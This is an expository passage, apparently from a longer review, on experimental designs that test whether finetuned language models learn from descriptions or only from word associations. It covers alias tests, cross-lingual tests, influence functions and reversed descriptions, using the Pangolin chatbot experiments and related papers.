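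Large batches also prevented the collapse. A batch is the set of texts a model processes before each update to its weights, and the larger batches contained more ordinary text. At a batch size of 256, verbatim repetition did nearly as well as paraphrase on these questions, and at 1,024 paraphrase had no consistent advantage.

In Experiment 1a, Berglund and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 with a batch size of 8. One pass through the identical copies worked better than five, as overfitting would predict. They call paraphrase "necessary and sufficient" in their setup, but it may have been necessary only because the batches were so small. Training on identical copies in large batches, mixed with ordinary text, could test this. Berglund and colleagues did mix in ordinary web text, but with the reworded descriptions rather than identical copies. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up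 80% of the data.

Lee and colleagues also rewrote the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages, which explain the same ideas from different angles. At the batch size of 1,024, a model trained only on these versions got 50.9% of the inference questions right, compared with 41.7% after training on paraphrases. These versions contained the test answers less often than the paraphrases did, so extra word matches cannot explain the gain.

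Varied explanations can, it seems, teach more than varied wording. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency and direct restatement of the claim mattered more than realism in synthetic documents, but direct restatement also strengthens links between words. A model trained on paraphrases could therefore score high by using either the concept or word associations, so the test has to distinguish the two.

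### Removing shared words from the test

The experimenter first lists the content words in the descriptions, the test prompt and the expected reply, then removes any that they share. For example, one of Pangolin's descriptions, "Respond to the input question in German", shares the word "input" with the usual prompt, which begins "Pangolin is given the input". A prompt such as "Someone asks Pangolin about the weather" avoids this, leaving only the name in common.

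Word overlap with the description matters as much in the expected reply as in the prompt. The German reply "Es ist sonnig" shares no words with an English description, but Quokka's stock phrase does. Rewording the prompt cannot remove that overlap, so Quokka does not belong in this kind of test.

Next comes a measurement of whatever overlap remains. A simple measure for a prompt p is:

overlap(p) = the largest value, over all descriptions d, of |words(p) ∩ words(d)| / |words(p)|

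Here words(p) is the set of content words in the prompt. A prompt that shares two of its four content words with a description has an overlap of 0.5 with it. The largest overlap is more informative than the average, because a string matcher can succeed with one good match among 300 descriptions. The experimenter can plot accuracy against this overlap. If accuracy falls toward the baseline as overlap approaches zero, the model was probably matching words. If accuracy stays level, word matching explains little of it. Meinke and Evans also varied the wording in their experiments and concluded that keyword matching could not account for their results.

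Counting shared words is a cruder way to measure overlap than comparing embeddings, the vectors a model computes to represent a text's meaning, but the result is easier to interpret. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that shared words affect such representations at every depth of a model, even in models trained specifically to compare meanings. A low similarity score could thus mean that two texts differ in wording, in meaning or in both.

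Finally, the experimenter keeps at least one sentence template out of training, and also tests the model in a different format and a different language. A held-out template alone is a weak control. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on invented facts in two artificial languages. In held-out templates, the models completed over 99% of facts correctly when tested in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the training data.

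### Training in one language and testing in another

Changing the language replaces nearly all the words at once. In Blum and colleagues' experiment, the two languages shared no words except names, cities and years. Models transferred facts from one language to the other only when their activations for the same fact were similar in both. Across training runs, a measure of this similarity correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

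In *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) ran this kind of test on ordinary pretrained models. They invented 400 people and finetuned each model on English questions and answers about when each person was born, when they died and where they lived. For half of the people, they also included the facts in a second language in the training data. They then questioned the models in that language about the other half.

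| Test language | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Qwen 3, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| French | 46.8% | 26.6% |
| Italian | 46.1% | 27.9% |
| Polish | 27.9% | 22.9% |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 16.2% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 7.8% |

Even these modest scores may overstate how well the models shared facts between languages. Lasik and colleagues chose Polish names and cities because they often stay the same in other languages. A French question could therefore contain the same name as the English training text and have the same city as its answer. A model could answer correctly just by associating the name with the city, if it could tell from the French words that the question was about a city.

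Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how much a text in one language is worth in another. They trained models from scratch on two languages and added texts about 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared between 0 and 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted this equation to the models' accuracy in language A:

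accuracy = α + β(A) × N(A) + β(B) × N(B)

The relative value of a foreign text about a fact is the gain in accuracy per foreign text divided by the gain per text in the language of the test. For English and Arabic, averaged over tests in each language, this ratio was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. At 0.9%, about 110 Arabic texts would improve accuracy on an English test as much as one English text.

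The researchers then replaced Arabic with a second copy of English that had the same words and grammar but its own set of tokens. The ratio was still about zero, even in a model with 7 billion weights. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their embeddings, the ratio rose to 82.7%. So although passing a cross-language test is informative, failing one does not show that the model was merely matching words. The model may have learned the fact well in one vocabulary but failed because nothing in its training connected that vocabulary to the other.

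A model's wrong answers can help explain why it failed. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question in Hindi with the year 1992. If the model cannot connect the same question in another language to that knowledge, its guesses should fall almost anywhere in history. If it has the knowledge but is less confident, they should scatter around 1992. For Pangolin, the equivalent check is whether the log-odds of a German reply have risen, even when the model still replies in English.

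Some facts are also easier to guess than others. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed all mentions of the tested entities from a model's Persian training text and obtained a score of 39.9% for transfer from English. Accuracy was low overall, but higher on the facts that should transfer than on the rest. The English model did not show this difference before its Persian training, so easier facts alone don't explain it.

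These experiments test facts, not behavior. The closest test of behavior is *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), which finetuned models only on English data and then scored their compassion in several languages. On the non-English questions, the original model scored 38.6%. Finetuning on coding examples raised this to 48.6%, while finetuning on general helpfulness examples lowered it to 22.9%. The difference between the two finetuned models was about four-fifths as large in other languages as in English. But the training data were demonstrations rather than descriptions, and a global shift in behavior could have produced the same pattern.

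No published experiment seems to train a model on descriptions of a behavior written in one language and test for the behavior in another. This would be easy to do with Pangolin, the chatbot described as replying in German. The descriptions could be in Polish, where "in German" is "po niemiecku", and the test prompt in English. Neither could be in German, since German descriptions would contain examples of the behavior and a German prompt would invite a German reply. The comparison model would train on Polish descriptions of the other chatbots.

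### Tracing a reply to its training documents

Influence functions approach the problem from the other end, by estimating which training documents contributed to a particular output. The direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and measure how much less likely the output became. Repeating this for every document is far too expensive, so researchers use an approximation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which for a document z and an output q is:

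influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient g(z) has one number for each weight in the model, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on the document. The gradient g(q) measures the same thing for the output. H is a matrix that describes how these effects change as the weights change. Without H, the formula multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. The total is large when learning the document and learning the output would push the weights in the same direction.

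Texts that share words tend to change the weights in similar ways during training, so word overlap alone can produce a high influence score. Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They found that surface features accounted for much of the influence, but that larger models drew more on text related in meaning and less on matching strings. Berglund and colleagues cited this as early evidence that scale makes out-of-context reasoning more likely.

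Newer work gives reasons to interpret the scores cautiously. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences for facts that only the full model had learned. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France, and another 66% mentioned just one. Some of the others merely shared a phrase such as "capital of" with the test.

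The results for grammar were more encouraging. Sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" could support a model's preference for "the boy hurt himself", which suggests that the model had learned something about the construction and not only the exact words. These models were far smaller than current ones, but larger models pose similar difficulties. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

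*Concept Influence* (2026) proposes reducing the effect of shared words by looking for documents that pushed the model's activations toward a concept, rather than documents that made one particular reply more likely. For Pangolin, the concept could be replying in German, represented by a direction in the model's activations taken from many different prompts. The result depends on how well the chosen direction captures the concept.

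Retraining without the descriptions is practical in an experiment as small as Pangolin's, and it is more reliable than influence functions. Influence functions are more useful when the training set is too large for retraining. Neither method shows whether the model used the descriptions' meaning.

### Explanations that survive a change of wording

Suppose a model trained on Polish descriptions answers in German when someone asks Pangolin in English about the weather, and the comparison model does not. Exact matching of the word "German" cannot explain this, because the word never appeared in finetuning, and a familiar sentence pattern cannot explain it either.

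Similarity between related words can still explain why a trained behavior carries over to another language. Pretraining gives "German", "Berlin" and the Polish word "niemiecki" ("German") related representations, so strengthening one may strengthen the others.

A bare concept association would pass as well, because it does not depend on wording, and more paraphrases would only strengthen it.

The test prompt still contains one word from the training text, the name "Pangolin", which may be the only word the model needs.

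## Alias tests

An alias test removes Pangolin's name from the prompt as well. The experimenter gives Pangolin an alias, a second name that never appears in training alongside the behavior, and uses only the alias in the test. For example, if a company called Latent makes Pangolin, the prompt asks how Latent's assistant would answer a question about the weather. To reply in German, the model has to connect Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German, because no training document mentions both Latent and German.

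### How to build one

1. Write descriptions that link the name to the behavior, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". None of them mentions the alias.
2. Write linking documents that connect the alias to the name, such as "Latent released Pangolin". None of them mentions German or any other language.
3. Search the training set for documents that contain both the alias and the behavior, and delete them.
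4. Finetune a model on both sets of documents, shuffled together. Finetune a comparison model on the same descriptions but with different linking documents, in which Latent makes some other chatbot.
5. Test both models with prompts that contain only the alias.

Berglund and colleagues designed Experiment 1c this way, though they describe no comparison model like the one in step 4. They kept the 300 descriptions of each chatbot from the earlier experiment and added 200 linking documents per chatbot. Each chatbot had two aliases. One of Pangolin's referred to its maker, Latent, and the other to its 64k context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A typical prompt began "The AI assistant with a 64k context window is given the input", followed by the question.

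### Leaks to check

An alias can suggest the behavior by itself. A model might answer in German as "the Rhineland company's assistant" without having read about Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues used the aliases "Latent" and "64k", which look harmless, but they also used "a retrieval-augmented AI", meaning a system that looks things up. That would be a poor alias for Aardvark, which gives calling codes. The comparison model in step 4 can reveal this problem, since an alias that suggests German would make that model answer in German too. Experimenters can also reassign the aliases at random for each training run.

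Shared document style is harder to spot. Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT write both sets of documents from the same template, starting from five handwritten sentences each time. A style common to all the chatbots is harmless because it doesn't indicate which chatbot an alias belongs to. But if Pangolin's descriptions and linking documents both happened to mention travel, and no other chatbot's did, the model could connect Latent with German through travel without using the name Pangolin. To check for this, an experimenter can mask the names, aliases and behaviors, train a simple classifier to identify the chatbot from each description, and run it on the linking documents. If it does better than chance, the two sets of documents share cues that identify the chatbot.

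Training software may also undo the separation, because it often saves computing time by joining several short documents into one long sequence, which can put a description right beside a linking document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, avoided this by padding each short text with filler instead. Side information can also reveal what an alias refers to. A birth date of 20 July 356 BC effectively identifies Alexander the Great, so they replaced exact dates with decades and centuries.

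Experiment 1c also has a possible leak. Its training set included demonstrations for three other chatbots, in which the assistant writes out a thought before replying. In one, the assistant reasons that Reshape's memory-efficient assistant is Barracuda and that Barracuda speaks French, then replies in French. These demonstrations do not mention Pangolin, but they contain the exact steps that the test requires. They also show a company's assistant replying in a foreign language, which might make the model slightly more likely to do so when it acts as any company's assistant.

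### What Experiment 1c found

The best model, LLaMA-1 with 13 billion weights, averaged 9% across the seven chatbots, compared with about 23% when the prompt gave the chatbot's name. On its own, 9% is weak evidence, since Berglund and colleagues attributed an earlier score of 6% to noise. The model could also average 9% by scoring 63% on one chatbot and 0% on the other six.

The GPT-3 models answered in German on most of Pangolin's test questions when the prompt consisted of the word "Input", the question, and then the alias followed by a colon. They scored close to zero on the other tasks in nearly every format.

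Berglund and colleagues argue that this German result "cannot be explained without out-of-context reasoning" because the description of the behavior shares no keywords with the prompt. A model that only matched the prompt to a memorized sentence would have nothing to match. This is nearly right, although some descriptions do contain "input" or "AI assistant". Those words are not specific to Pangolin, so they could hardly have singled out German.

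A global shift toward German is a more serious rival explanation, because the result depended heavily on format. In the researchers' usual format, the largest GPT-3 model answered in German about 0% of the time even when the prompt named Pangolin. It would be odd if GPT-3 could not connect Pangolin to German in that format but could connect Latent to German in another, unless the second format itself encouraged German. An English sentence after one label, followed by a second label, looks a bit like a translation exercise, and the finetuning text had just mentioned German hundreds of times.

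The low scores on the other tasks do not count against this explanation. A model that answered every alias in German would earn full marks for Pangolin and close to nothing for most of the others. Testing the explanation requires knowing how often the same models, in the same format, answered the *other* chatbots' aliases in German. If they rarely did, the researchers are right that the models combined two documents. The published accuracies do not show how often this happened, so "cannot" is too strong.

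### Random strings as aliases

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a much better controlled alias test, which tested facts instead of behavior. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random strings. A training text they call a definition linked a string to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Other training texts contained six questions and answers about each person, such as when they were born and what they did, and referred to the person only by the string. The model, Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, had already learned in pretraining that Cleopatra was a queen. If it also learned the definition, it could combine the two to answer "What did xyz do?".

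Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. With the reliable tag, the answers in training matched the person in the definition, and with the unreliable tag, they matched someone else. The first stage of training included definitions and questions, and the second included only definitions of new people.

| Stage | Definition | Questions in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
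| First | Reliable tag, true | Five of six | 1,000 |
| First | Unreliable tag, false | Five of six | 1,000 |
| First | None | Five of six | 400 |
| Second | Reliable tag, true | None | 320 |
| Second | Unreliable tag, true | None | 320 |
| Second | New tag, true | None | 320 |
| Neither | None | None | 240 |

Another 400 people kept their real names, which showed how well the model did on the questions without any aliases.

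Two of these groups are baselines. The people with questions but no definition show how much the model can work out from the other answers. For example, someone born in the 18th century probably died in the 18th or 19th. The people whose aliases never appeared in training show how often the model guesses correctly, which is more than never because questions about gender or occupation have few plausible answers.

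After the first stage, the model answered the held-out questions better for people with true definitions than for people with none, so it had used information from the definitions to answer questions in other documents. After the second stage, it answered questions better about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable tag, even though both sets of definitions were now true. The researchers repeated this with 20 seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, so neither a suggestive alias nor a lucky tag can explain the results.

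The simplest kind of word association does not easily explain the tag effect. Every definition puts one alias next to one name, so a model that only counted which words appear together should learn them all equally well. But the model need not have understood that one source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, even before the second stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag moved the weights in a direction more similar to that of learning the matching answers. The first stage may simply have trained the model to form stronger associations after that tag.

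### Three awkward results

False definitions also had an effect. The model did slightly worse on held-out questions about people whose definitions had an unreliable tag than about people with no definition. It had partly learned links that its training questions contradicted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to "association by proximity". This is their most worrying finding for anyone who wants to treat a passed alias test as evidence of a concept, because it shows that placing an alias next to a name can be enough to change what the model says about the alias.

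In a variation, the reliable tag sometimes introduced false definitions and the unreliable tag sometimes introduced true ones. When the tags were right for 95% of people, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.

Word order also mattered. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did very poorly if the definition had put the name before the alias. A system that predicts the next word might well learn a link only from "xyz" to "Cleopatra", but someone who understood that the two are the same person could use the fact in either direction. For Pangolin, "Latent released Pangolin" should help the model get from the alias to the name, while "Pangolin comes from Latent" may not. Experimenters should therefore check that enough linking documents put the alias first.

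When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag, which it met only in the second stage, than on those with the reliable tag. If it had learned to trust the reliable source, it should have done better with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did do better with the reliable tag. The safest reading is that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag, and that the evidence for special trust in the reliable one depends on the training schedule.

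### From behavior back to the name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the test by giving the model the behavior and asking for the name, instead of giving it an alias and looking for the behavior. The prompt contains neither the name nor an alias, only replies of the kind described in the training data.

The researchers finetuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots. The chatbots were Pangolin, Albatross (which here gives only wrong yes-or-no answers) and a new one, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers read the descriptions to make sure none contained an example of the behavior. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked what it was called and how it behaved.

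After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common chatbot name, less than 1% of the time. As expected, models without the descriptions never identified themselves this way. However, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any examples, so Pangolin was already its most common answer. Showing it replies in French would be a useful extra check. If it still called itself Pangolin, it would be associating the name with foreign languages in general or defaulting to its most common answer.

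The test did not work for the other two chatbots, or with GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's style of reply than before. The researchers note that "Pangolin" takes fewer tokens than the other names, but this would not explain why the model also described Pangolin's behavior correctly more often than the others'. Perhaps German is much easier to recognize. Pretraining data often pairs German text with the word "German", but it rarely includes a remark that every word in a text begins with a vowel.

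In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on Axolotl-style replies in seven rounds. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in the replies began with vowels, and in the last, more than 90% did. The model that had read the descriptions averaged about 50% after four rounds, while a model that had not read them needed all seven to get there. This suggests the descriptions made the behavior easier to learn, even though no round mentioned Axolotl.

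The comparison is loose because the second model had received no descriptions of any chatbot. The two models therefore differed in everything such finetuning changes, including a tendency toward shorter replies, which the researchers noticed and could not rule out as a factor. The model also named itself inconsistently. It called itself Axolotl more often at first, but less and less from the second round on. By the sixth round it did so less often than at the start, although it was using more words beginning with a vowel than ever. It may have been forgetting the descriptions, as Imran and colleagues suggest, or it may never have used the name to guide its replies.

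### A pass can come from a chain of associations

A model that passes an alias test with no leaks and no global shift must have used the linking documents, but it may have learned only which words appear together in them. "Latent" appeared near "Pangolin", and "Pangolin" appeared near "German". The model could get from "Latent" to "German" through these two word associations, without representing Latent as a company, Pangolin as its product or German as the language the product speaks.

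Imran and colleagues raise the same problem for their own result. The model might reason in two steps, from the replies to a description and from the description to a name. Or training might have given the name and its description such similar internal representations that activating one activates the other. To tell these apart, they propose a test they did not run, with questions such as which chatbot would *not* have given these replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian (true of an axolotl but not a pangolin). In their view, spreading activation could produce the name but not the answers to such questions.

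In the ordinary alias test, the experimenter can separate the explanations more directly by changing the linking documents so that the alias and the name still appear together but are related in a different way.

| What the linking documents claim | Chain of associations predicts | Concept of Pangolin predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent makes Pangolin | German | German |
| Latent's main rival makes Pangolin | German | No German |
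| Latent makes a different chatbot | No German | No German |

Only the second row distinguishes the two kinds of model. A model that follows a chain of associations will still speak German as Latent's assistant, because "Latent" and "Pangolin" still appear side by side, but one that has learned who makes what should not. The effect of the false definitions in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect real models to behave somewhere between the two, so the size of the drop from the first row to the second is more informative than a pass or fail.

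The alias test is still useful because it excludes a direct link from the words of the prompt to the behavior. It also shows that the model can use two documents together, whatever the mechanism. However, a chain of links between concepts is still a bare concept association.

### A failure can come from the joining

A model that fails an alias test might have learned everything about Pangolin but be unable to combine two facts in a single step. The failure therefore doesn't prove that the model had only learned to associate the name "Pangolin" with German.

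In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) showed how complete this inability can be. They finetuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented couples, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the two facts about a couple were never in the same document. For 450 couples, the training set also included questions that required combining the two facts, along with the answers. They tested the models on the other 243 couples.

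The models recalled the single facts about these couples perfectly. They also did well on questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" if they could write out the steps first. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine predicted the correct cities about as poorly as the same cities shuffled among the couples, so measuring log-odds would not have revealed an improvement that accuracy missed.

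One change made a large difference. When the second fact came from pretraining, a model could sometimes combine it with a new one. After learning that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights could sometimes say who created that person's favorite language. Over many such questions it averaged about 20% without written reasoning. This pattern fits the other experiments fairly well:

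| Experiment | From alias or person to the middle term | From the middle term to the answer | Result without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, couples | New | New | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, favorite things | New | Known from pretraining | About 20% |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues, first stage | New | Known from pretraining | Better with a true definition than with none |
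| Berglund and colleagues, Experiment 1c | New | New | 9% at best |

The German replies in Experiment 1c are then the exception. Both links were new, so the models should have struggled to combine them. This is another reason to check whether the models were answering everyone in German.

A possible cause of the failure makes it especially relevant to Pangolin. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch and found that the second fact was the bottleneck. If a model had seen the second fact only on its own, its lower layers worked out the middle term correctly, but its upper layers had never learned to look up facts from it. In an alias test of behavior, the second fact is the description, which by design the model has seen only on its own. The model is therefore likely to fail the test even if it has learned the description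 well.

The weakness also appears in larger, more recent models. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports it at 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, even with the facts stated in the prompt. Newer commercial models have improved at combining facts from their original training. In the blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. This result doesn't show whether such models can also combine two facts from finetuning, which is what matters for an alias test.

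### Remedies and their costs

Before attributing a failure to a missing concept or to a failure to combine the two facts, an experimenter should test each fact separately, by checking whether the model can say which chatbot Latent makes and whether it answers in German when the prompt names Pangolin. If the model fails either check, the alias test can show little. The largest GPT-3 model failed the second check in the usual prompt format, so its failure with the aliases in that format is very weak evidence for either explanation.

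If both links work but the test still fails, the experimenter can put the two facts into one document, for example by introducing Latent as the maker of Pangolin and describing Pangolin's replies a few sentences later. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, this raised accuracy above chance when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Accuracy stayed above chance when a sentence or two of other details about the same couple separated the two facts, but fell back to chance when facts about ten other couples separated them.

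Putting the first and last terms in the same text seriously weakens the test. As Balesni and colleagues point out, the first term then directly predicts the last. For Pangolin, one document would contain both "Latent" and "German", which the alias test was designed to avoid, so a pass would no longer rule out a direct association between the two words.

A less drastic remedy is to let the model reason before it answers. It might write that the assistant with the 64k context window is Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German, then reply in German. But once the model writes "Pangolin", the name is in its context, and the rest of the test is the same as one that named Pangolin in the prompt. The written steps show that the model can recall both links, but they are little evidence that a concept of Pangolin guides its replies.

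Written reasoning can also require extra training. Balesni and colleagues found that accuracy with written reasoning fell sharply when they removed examples of such reasoning from the training set, and in Experiment 1c, prompts meant to elicit reasoning gave no significant advantage. Written reasoning is still a good diagnostic. If a model passes with it and fails without it, the model has both facts but has trouble combining them, so the failure is not evidence that it lacks the concept.

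The experimenter can also choose an alias that the model learned in pretraining, such as "the chatbot that shares its name with a scaly anteater", just as one might describe countries and then test on their capital cities. The experimenter then doesn't need to write linking documents, so none can leak. But the experimenter no longer controls what else the model associates with the alias, so the comparison model becomes more important. The results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suggest that connecting the alias to the description would be no easier, because the description is still a new fact that appeared only by itself in training.

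## Reversed, negated and conflicting descriptions

An experimenter can expose a bare concept association by keeping the words of the descriptions, changing the claim they make, and checking whether the model's behavior changes with the claim. Paraphrase and alias tests cannot expose such an association.

Reversing a description means replacing its claim with the opposite one, so that some models train on "Pangolin answers in German, not French" and others on "Pangolin answers in French, not German". Negating it means denying the claim without offering an alternative, as in "Pangolin never answers in German". An experimenter can also pair the unchanged description with demonstrations that suggest a different behavior, such as every other chatbot from Pangolin's maker replying in English.

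| Design | Bare concept association predicts | Concept of Pangolin predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The same mix of German and French after either description | Whichever language the description affirms |
| Negation | More German than the comparison model | No more German than the comparison model |
| Conflict with demonstrations | Some shift toward German | Some shift toward German |

Conflict cannot tell the two explanations apart, but it measures how much a description counts when other evidence opposes it.

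Reversal is usually easier to interpret than negation. An untrained model almost never answers an English question in German, so a denial can barely reduce how often it does. If German stays rare after "never", the model may have learned the denial or it may have learned nothing, and the experimenter has to ask it about Pangolin to find out. A reversed description predicts a visible change either way. Word order needs care, because in "German, not French" the affirmed language is also nearer the name. Adding sentences such as "Pangolin avoids French and answers in German", which put the denied language nearer the name, balances this.

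### Sorry or Sure

Meinke and Evans combined reversal with conflict in their experiment on an assistant that refuses to give medical advice, using 16 body parts and 16 household objects. The demonstrations for Llama-2 7B Chat contained refusals, which start with "Sorry", and answers about objects, which start with "Sure". In each run, the researchers replaced the demonstrations for four randomly chosen body parts and four randomly chosen objects with descriptions, in 200 wordings each.

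The descriptions told the assistant to give advice for two of the four body parts and to refuse for the other two. The objects had the same split. Half of the descriptions therefore contradicted the pattern in the demonstrations, and half agreed with it.

The split guards against a global shift. Training on hundreds of sentences about answering questions might make a model more willing to answer anything, and if every description had called for advice, that would have looked like learning. The researchers' measure, the direction-adjusted effect, takes the split into account. For one item it is:

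effect = s × [ln(p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) with descriptions − ln(p(Sure) / p(Sorry)) without]

The sign s is +1 if the item's description calls for advice and −1 if it calls for refusal. "Without" refers to a comparison model trained only on the demonstrations. The result is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

Suppose the descriptions raise the log-odds of "Sure" by 0.8 for ears, where they call for advice, and by 0.2 for knees, where they call for refusal. The average effect in the described direction is (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. This calculation removes the 0.5 rise common to both items and leaves the part that depends on each description's content.

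The measure subtracts whatever the two sides share, so a bare concept association would also drop out, as long as the descriptions on both sides used much the same words. This is a major strength of the measure, but it also prevents us from telling how much bare association there was.

The comparison models learned their demonstrations well, choosing correctly between "Sorry" and "Sure" 95% of the time on items they had not seen. Their median probability for "Sure" was 89% on objects and 1% on body parts. Adding the descriptions had an average effect of 0.58 nats over 20 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.94.

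The researchers also added true descriptions of items that did appear in the demonstrations, as evidence that descriptions predict behavior. Similar evidence had helped in the Pangolin experiment, but here the effect was 0.42 nats, too close to 0.58 to count as a difference.

The paper mistakenly equates 0.58 nats with a rise from 1% to 3% in the probability of "Sure". A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by e^0.58, or about 1.79, gives 1.79 to 99, which is a probability of 1.8%. Reaching 3% would take 1.12 nats, which is above the top of the interval. So chance can hardly explain the descriptions' effect, but the assistant would still have refused about 98 times in 100.

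### Teachers in Italy

The second experiment used a task that needs no chat format, so Meinke and Evans could run it on four sizes of GPT-3 and two of Llama-2. Given a prompt such as "Teacher from Luxembourg:", the model writes a profile that begins with "Male" or "Female". In the 300 demonstrations, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the other way round. The descriptions covered six countries absent from the demonstrations, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. They stated that nearly all teachers were women in one country of each pair and that nearly all were men in the other.

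For each choice of countries, the researchers also trained models on text in which every claim was reversed and nothing else changed. The same country had mostly female teachers in one model's training text and mostly male teachers in another's.

The wording of the descriptions matters even more. About half of the 200 sentences stating that Italian teachers are mostly men state that almost all are men, and the rest state that almost none are women. "Italy" therefore appears beside words for men and words for women about equally often, whichever claim the sentences make. A model that learned only which words occur together would show no effect.

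All six models showed a positive effect. This is good evidence that they learned more than which words occur together, but it doesn't prove that they understood the denials. If the affirmative sentences pushed a model 1.0 nat in the right direction and the denials pushed it 0.4 nats in the wrong one, the average would still be 0.3. The paper doesn't report training a model only on the sentence "Almost no teachers in Italy are women" and its rewordings, which would show whether the model understood the denial. A model that learned only the word association would predict more women, while one that understood the sentence would predict fewer.

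The effect was larger in Llama-2, at 1.46 nats for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.99 for the 13-billion one. In GPT-3 it ranged from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.52 in the largest, which has over 400 times as many weights. An effect of 1.46 nats raises a probability of 20% to about 52%, and 0.52 nats raises it to about 30%. A model that followed the descriptions fully would raise it to roughly 90%, an increase of 3.58 nats.

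### Taking the words away

Meinke and Evans then removed possible word matches one at a time. In the table, "supporting descriptions" are true descriptions of countries that appeared in the demonstrations. All figures are in nats.

| Version | Llama-2 7B | With supporting descriptions | GPT-3 175B | With supporting descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Tested on cities | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
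| No country named | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| No gender word | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Reordered output | 0.87 | 0.79 | not run | not run |

The GPT-3 figures and the first two Llama rows are averages over eight runs. The other Llama rows use at most four runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

"No gender word" replaced "male" and "female" in the descriptions with "man", "woman" and their plurals, so the exact word the model has to write never appeared beside the country. Llama still kept almost three quarters of the effect. This rules out copying a stored word as the explanation, but not word similarity, because "women" and "Female" are near synonyms.

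The reordered version put the name before the gender in every profile, so a model effectively chose the gender when it wrote "Maria" or "Juan", before it reached the word "Female" or "Male". The researchers sampled 1,000 profiles per country and counted the genders. The models sometimes recited a description of the country instead of writing a profile, but over 90% of the samples gave a gender. The effect was 0.87 nats, which shows that the descriptions did more than raise the probability of one word directly after the prompt.

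### From Italy to Rome

The effect fell most when the prompt named the capital city instead of the country, from 1.46 nats to 0.35 for Llama. The prompt "Teacher from Rome:" shares only the word for the profession with the descriptions of Italy, so a learned link from the word "Italy" to the word "women" cannot explain the remaining 0.35. A shift in the same direction across all prompts cannot explain it either, because the descriptions made opposite claims about different countries.

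The lost 1.11 nats are harder to interpret. They may reflect a surface association with the country's name, or the model may have learned the claim about Italy but failed to combine it with the fact that Rome is in Italy. Models in the alias experiments also had trouble combining two facts when the second was new and had appeared only by itself in training.

GPT-3's effect fell only from 0.52 on countries to 0.31 on cities. Llama's effect was nearly three times as large as GPT-3's on countries but almost the same on cities, so perhaps most of Llama's advantage depended on the names.

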